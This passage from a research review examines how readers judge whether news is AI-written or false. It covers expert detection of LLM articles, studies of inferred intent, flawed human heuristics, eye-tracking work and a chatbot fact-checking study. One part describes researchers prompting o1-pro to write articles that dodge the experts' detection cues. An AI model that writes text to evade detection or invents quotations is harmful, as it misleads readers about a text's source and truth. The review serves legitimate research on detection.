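| AI-written articles called AI-written | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human-written articles called AI-written | About 52% | 3.3% |
| d′ for source | About 0.1 | About 3.3 |
| Average confidence | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The non-experts were close to guessing, like most readers in the studies of source judgement, but were nearly as confident as the experts.

The experts then judged four more sets of 60 articles, so luck on the first set is unlikely to explain their accuracy. The later sets included articles by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro, some of them reworded or written to evade detection. Over all 300 articles, the experts' majority vote was wrong only once. Individually, they were right about 91% of the time on average. If five people were each right that often and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority vote would be right about 99% of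 the time, so combining the experts' votes can explain the near-perfect result.

Skill at spotting AI-written articles can also be fragile. One expert caught at least 87% of them in each of the first three sets, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of those that o1-pro had written to evade detection. An accuracy score would show this drop but not its cause, which appears in the expert's written explanations. The expert had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of both.

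GPT-4o sorted the experts' explanations into categories the researchers had drawn up. Experts mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of them, usually words that LLMs overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Sentence structure came next (35.9%), including the habit of listing things in threes. Experts also mentioned grammar and punctuation (24.8%), lack of originality (23.7%) and quotations in which everyone talks the same way (22.3%). One expert looked at invented names, and Emily or Sarah appeared in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

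Non-experts looked at some of the same features but misread them. They treated any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which made them suspect ordinary journalism. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but the reverse was true.

Both groups were judging whether a person or a model wrote each article, not whether it was true. The researchers did not study factual accuracy because it did not seem to be an important cue for the annotators. The cues about quotations are the most closely related to accuracy, since a model working from a headline has to invent what people said. But the experts noticed that the quotations sounded alike and didn't check whether anyone had said them.

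All the models in this experiment date from 2024, and the words that gave them away may not give away current ones.

### What readers think a headline implies

In *Misinfo Reaction Frames*, Gabriel, Hallinan and colleagues (2021) collected 25,164 headlines and claims about Covid-19, climate change and cancer, some from reliable sources and some misinformation. Paid online workers read each headline and completed the thought "the writer is implying that…" in their own words. They also described how readers would feel and act, rated how likely people were to read or share the article, and judged whether it was real news or misinformation.

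The researchers kept only the 80 workers who labelled at least 70% of headlines correctly in a trial. Two workers judging the same headline agreed on whether it was real 79% of the time.

A free-text answer can tell us more about the intent a reader infers than a rating of malice can. For the headline "Thai police arrested a cat for disobeying the curfew order", a worker wrote that the writer was implying that "governments are ludicrous and obtuse". GPT-2, trained on the workers' answers, correctly labelled the headline misinformation but missed its point, giving the implied message as "animals can be dangerous".

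Gabriel and colleagues then tested whether showing readers an inferred intent would change their trust in a headline. Workers from the same pool rated how trustworthy a headline seemed on a five-point scale, read a model-written implication, and rated the headline again. The test used 196 headlines, half real and half misinformation, and implications from three 2019 models: two sizes of Google's T5 and a large version of GPT-2.

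| Model | Trust rose | Trust fell | Correlation between change in trust and truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 8.3% | 7.8% | 0.24 |
| T5-large | 7.7% | 9.8% | −0.03 |
| GPT-2 large | 9.7% | 13.1% | −0.04 |

According to the paper's summary, the implications can raise trust in real news and lower it in misinformation. Only T5-base's implications did both, and the correlation was weak (p = 0.018, which falls just short of the strictest correction for testing three models). The other two models' implications tended to lower trust in both kinds of headline, as the Canadian warning video did. T5-large's implications received the highest quality ratings, so readers can find an account of a writer's intent convincing even when it doesn't help them tell true from false. No group rated the headlines twice without seeing an implication, so some of the changes may just be second thoughts.

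### Intent and errors that nobody intended

Fake news is false and made to mislead, so a reader who finds that an article is false still has to judge whether it was meant to mislead. A reporter who misreads a table, a satirist and a propagandist can all publish the same false sentence for different purposes. The purpose matters in practice because a newspaper that made a mistake will usually correct it, while a propagandist will not.

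The workers' answers in *Misinfo Reaction Frames* record the message that a reader takes from a headline, not purpose in this sense, since a satirist and a propagandist might both imply that governments are ludicrous. Gabriel and colleagues chose the reader's view because the original writer's purpose is hard to recover once a story has passed through social media. They also limited their study to misinformation that people may spread without meaning to deceive.

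LLMs make purpose even harder to rate. Suppose a local paper asks a model to turn the minutes of a council meeting into a story, and the model makes up a quotation from the mayor. The paper wanted a cheap, accurate report, and the model had no purpose in making up the quotation. Many of the made-up claims found in the audit of American newspapers were probably errors of this kind.

Suppose a rival of the mayor asks the model to invent the same quotation and posts the same story. The two articles are identical, but only the second is fake news. No reader could tell which one is fake by reading them, so a rating of perceived intent can't be judged right or wrong from the text alone. The rating reflects what the reader assumes about the topic, the outlet or whoever benefits from the story.

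Those assumptions are worth recording because they may explain why someone rejects a true story. But "Did the author mean harm?" is a poor question when the author could be the model, the person who instructed it or the editor who published the result. In the South African study, the researchers told GPT-4o that they wanted ideas for a novel, so a reader couldn't have learned their real purpose even from the prompt. It would be clearer to ask whether somebody wanted readers to believe something false, with "it was a mistake", "it was a joke" and "can't tell" among the answers. Readers would have to answer before learning whether the article was false, unlike the Virginia Tech evaluators.

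### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and that when asked why they did something, they offer whatever cause seems plausible. This objection applies to every explanation readers give in these studies.

In one of their demonstrations, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

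Another experiment suggests how readers could reverse cause and effect when they explain their judgments. Students watched an interview in which a teacher with a European accent behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version found the accent irritating and said it had made them like the teacher less. But the accent was the same in both versions, so their dislike of the teacher must have affected how they judged the accent. In the same way, a reader who has already decided that a story is false may start to find its prose clumsy, then sincerely name the prose as the reason. This could have happened with the South African participants, who ticked their reasons after giving their ratings.

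Nisbett and Wilson say that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, and they don't claim that people are always wrong. They expect accurate reports when the real influence is easy to notice and is a plausible cause. A hospital that does not exist meets both conditions, as does the word "testament" for an experienced reader, but an article's position in a list and how easily it reads meet neither.

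Researchers can also check the reasons readers give. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, had 4,600 people judge whether a person or an AI had written personal profiles of the kind found on job, dating and holiday-rental sites. Accuracy in the three main experiments was between 50% and 52%, and neither bonus payments nor immediate feedback improved it.

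Participants explained one of their judgements. Many said that details about family or life experience, or the use of "I", suggested a human writer. The researchers then measured such features in the profiles and calculated which predicted participants' answers and which predicted the true source.

| Feature of the profile | Participants' answers | True source |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% more likely to say AI | 23% more likely to be AI |
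| Repetitive content | 8% more likely to say AI | 47% more likely to be AI |
| Grammatical problems | 5% more likely to say AI | 15% less likely to be AI |
| Long words or rare word pairs | More likely to say AI | Less likely to be AI |
| "I" or family topics | Less likely to say AI | No significant link |

The table shows separately whether a stated reason influenced people and whether it was a good reason. Family topics swayed people in the direction they described, but didn't help them judge correctly. Grammar mistakes misled them, as they did the non-experts among the freelancers. People could have reached 58.8% accuracy by using only nonsense and repetition as clues.

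A correlation can't show that a feature caused an answer, since profiles that mention family may differ in other ways. Jakesch and colleagues therefore used the cues they had found to select AI-written profiles that people were likely to judge human. New participants judged these human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people. This is good evidence that the cues matter, but the cues leave most of each decision unexplained. A statistical model that used them predicted individual answers correctly only 57.6% of the time.

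Russell and colleagues tested the expert freelancers' explanations by compiling their lists of clues into a guidebook and telling o1-pro to write articles that avoided those clues. Four of the five experts still caught between 87% and 100% of these articles. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the guidebook and asked it to detect the same articles, it caught about 3%. The experts may have noticed things that they hadn't written down, or GPT-4o may have been bad at applying what they wrote. Their explanations were useful but didn't fully describe how they decided.

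### Watching readers instead of asking them

Another check is to record what readers do. Reading time is the easiest measure to collect, and in the JudgeGPT study, slower judgements of source were more often right. Eye trackers record how long a reader's gaze rests on each point, how often it jumps, and the size of the pupils, which grow with mental effort.

*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how readers' eyes respond to fake news. Several studies found that readers' gaze rests longer and their pupils widen when they read it. In one experiment with real and fake articles by people and by AI, readers did about as well as chance at telling whether a person or AI had written each article. But software trained on their gaze and other bodily signals could predict the source, so the text had affected readers in ways their answers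 did not show.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports a similar result for health texts. Using gaze, heart and skin measurements from 40 people, software was 73% accurate at predicting whether readers would say they trusted a text, compared with 65% at predicting whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The evidence is mixed. *Human Brains Can't Detect Fake News* (2022) compared people's brain activity as they read real and fake articles and found no difference. The participants were also poor at telling the articles apart.

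Even clear differences in eye movements can be hard to interpret. Prajod and colleagues analysed the eye movements of 34 people reading news that ChatGPT had edited or partly written. Readers gazed longer and made more eye movements when a one-line notice disclosed the use of AI than when there was no notice, though they did not report more effort. The researchers think the short notice left readers with a question it did not answer. But a long gaze could equally mean suspicion, difficulty or interest, and everyone read the articles without a notice first, so the order may have affected the results. Eye movements can show which sentence held a reader's attention and the reader's explanation can suggest why, so the two together are better evidence than either alone.

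Checking behaviour is easier to interpret, because a reader who looks something up evidently wants to know more. The French students showed this behaviour when they requested fact-checks, but the South Africans only said they had double-checked other news. A log of the pages they opened would have shown whether they did and what they found.

### Right with a chatbot, and then without one

More readers now check news with a chatbot. Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* cites Pew Research Center findings that one in five American teenagers regularly gets news from LLMs. If a chatbot helps a reader reach the right answer, a high score may be a poor measure of the reader's own ability. A four-week study at the MIT Media Lab separated that ability from the chatbot's help.

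Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, recruited 105 people online and analysed the 67 who completed every session and paid attention. At the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, participants judged four news pictures with headlines, two real and two AI-generated. They then judged each one again after discussing it with a GPT-4o-based chatbot, which could search the web and argued for the correct answer. Finally, they judged new items alone.

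| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy after talking to the chatbot, compared with just before | 21.3 points higher on average |
| Accuracy alone at the start of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | 6.8 points lower (95% interval: 15.3 lower to 1.7 higher) |
| Accuracy alone on new items at the end of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | 15.3 points lower (p < 0.001) |

The study's design partly explains the gain with the chatbot. The researchers removed six of their 55 items because the chatbot had misjudged them, so participants never discussed an item it was known to get wrong. People who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. The study can't show how many people would have accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot.

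The start-of-session figure is the best measure of lasting skill because it was taken two weeks after the last conversation, and it shows no sign of learning. *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reported the same result within a single session, in an earlier experiment with 80 people. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot and fell back to 60% on new items.

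The 15-point drop at the end of sessions is harder to explain. Participants caught fewer fakes, while their accuracy on real items barely changed, so they had become worse at telling the two apart as well as more inclined to answer "real". Rani and colleagues suspect that people had come to depend on the chatbot and grown less vigilant, but they acknowledge that tiredness may have contributed. The fakes were AI-generated pictures with captions, so the result may not carry over to written articles.

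Participants' accounts of their progress did not match these scores. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as "Progressive Learners", who began sceptical of the chatbot and came to feel that it was teaching them. One credited it with teaching them to cross-check sources. The published scores cover all 67 people together, so these 18 may have done better than the rest, but the group as a whole had not improved. The classes are also loose, since the researchers quote the same answers from one participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

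People tended to judge fakes better on their own afterwards if the chatbot had asked guiding questions in the recorded conversations (a correlation of 0.29, p = 0.047), although such questions went with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation. Guiding questions might therefore teach more, but the researchers compared many conversational habits, so this correlation could be due to chance.

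The study had no group that judged the same items over the same month without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from the chatbot and how much from tiredness or harder items.
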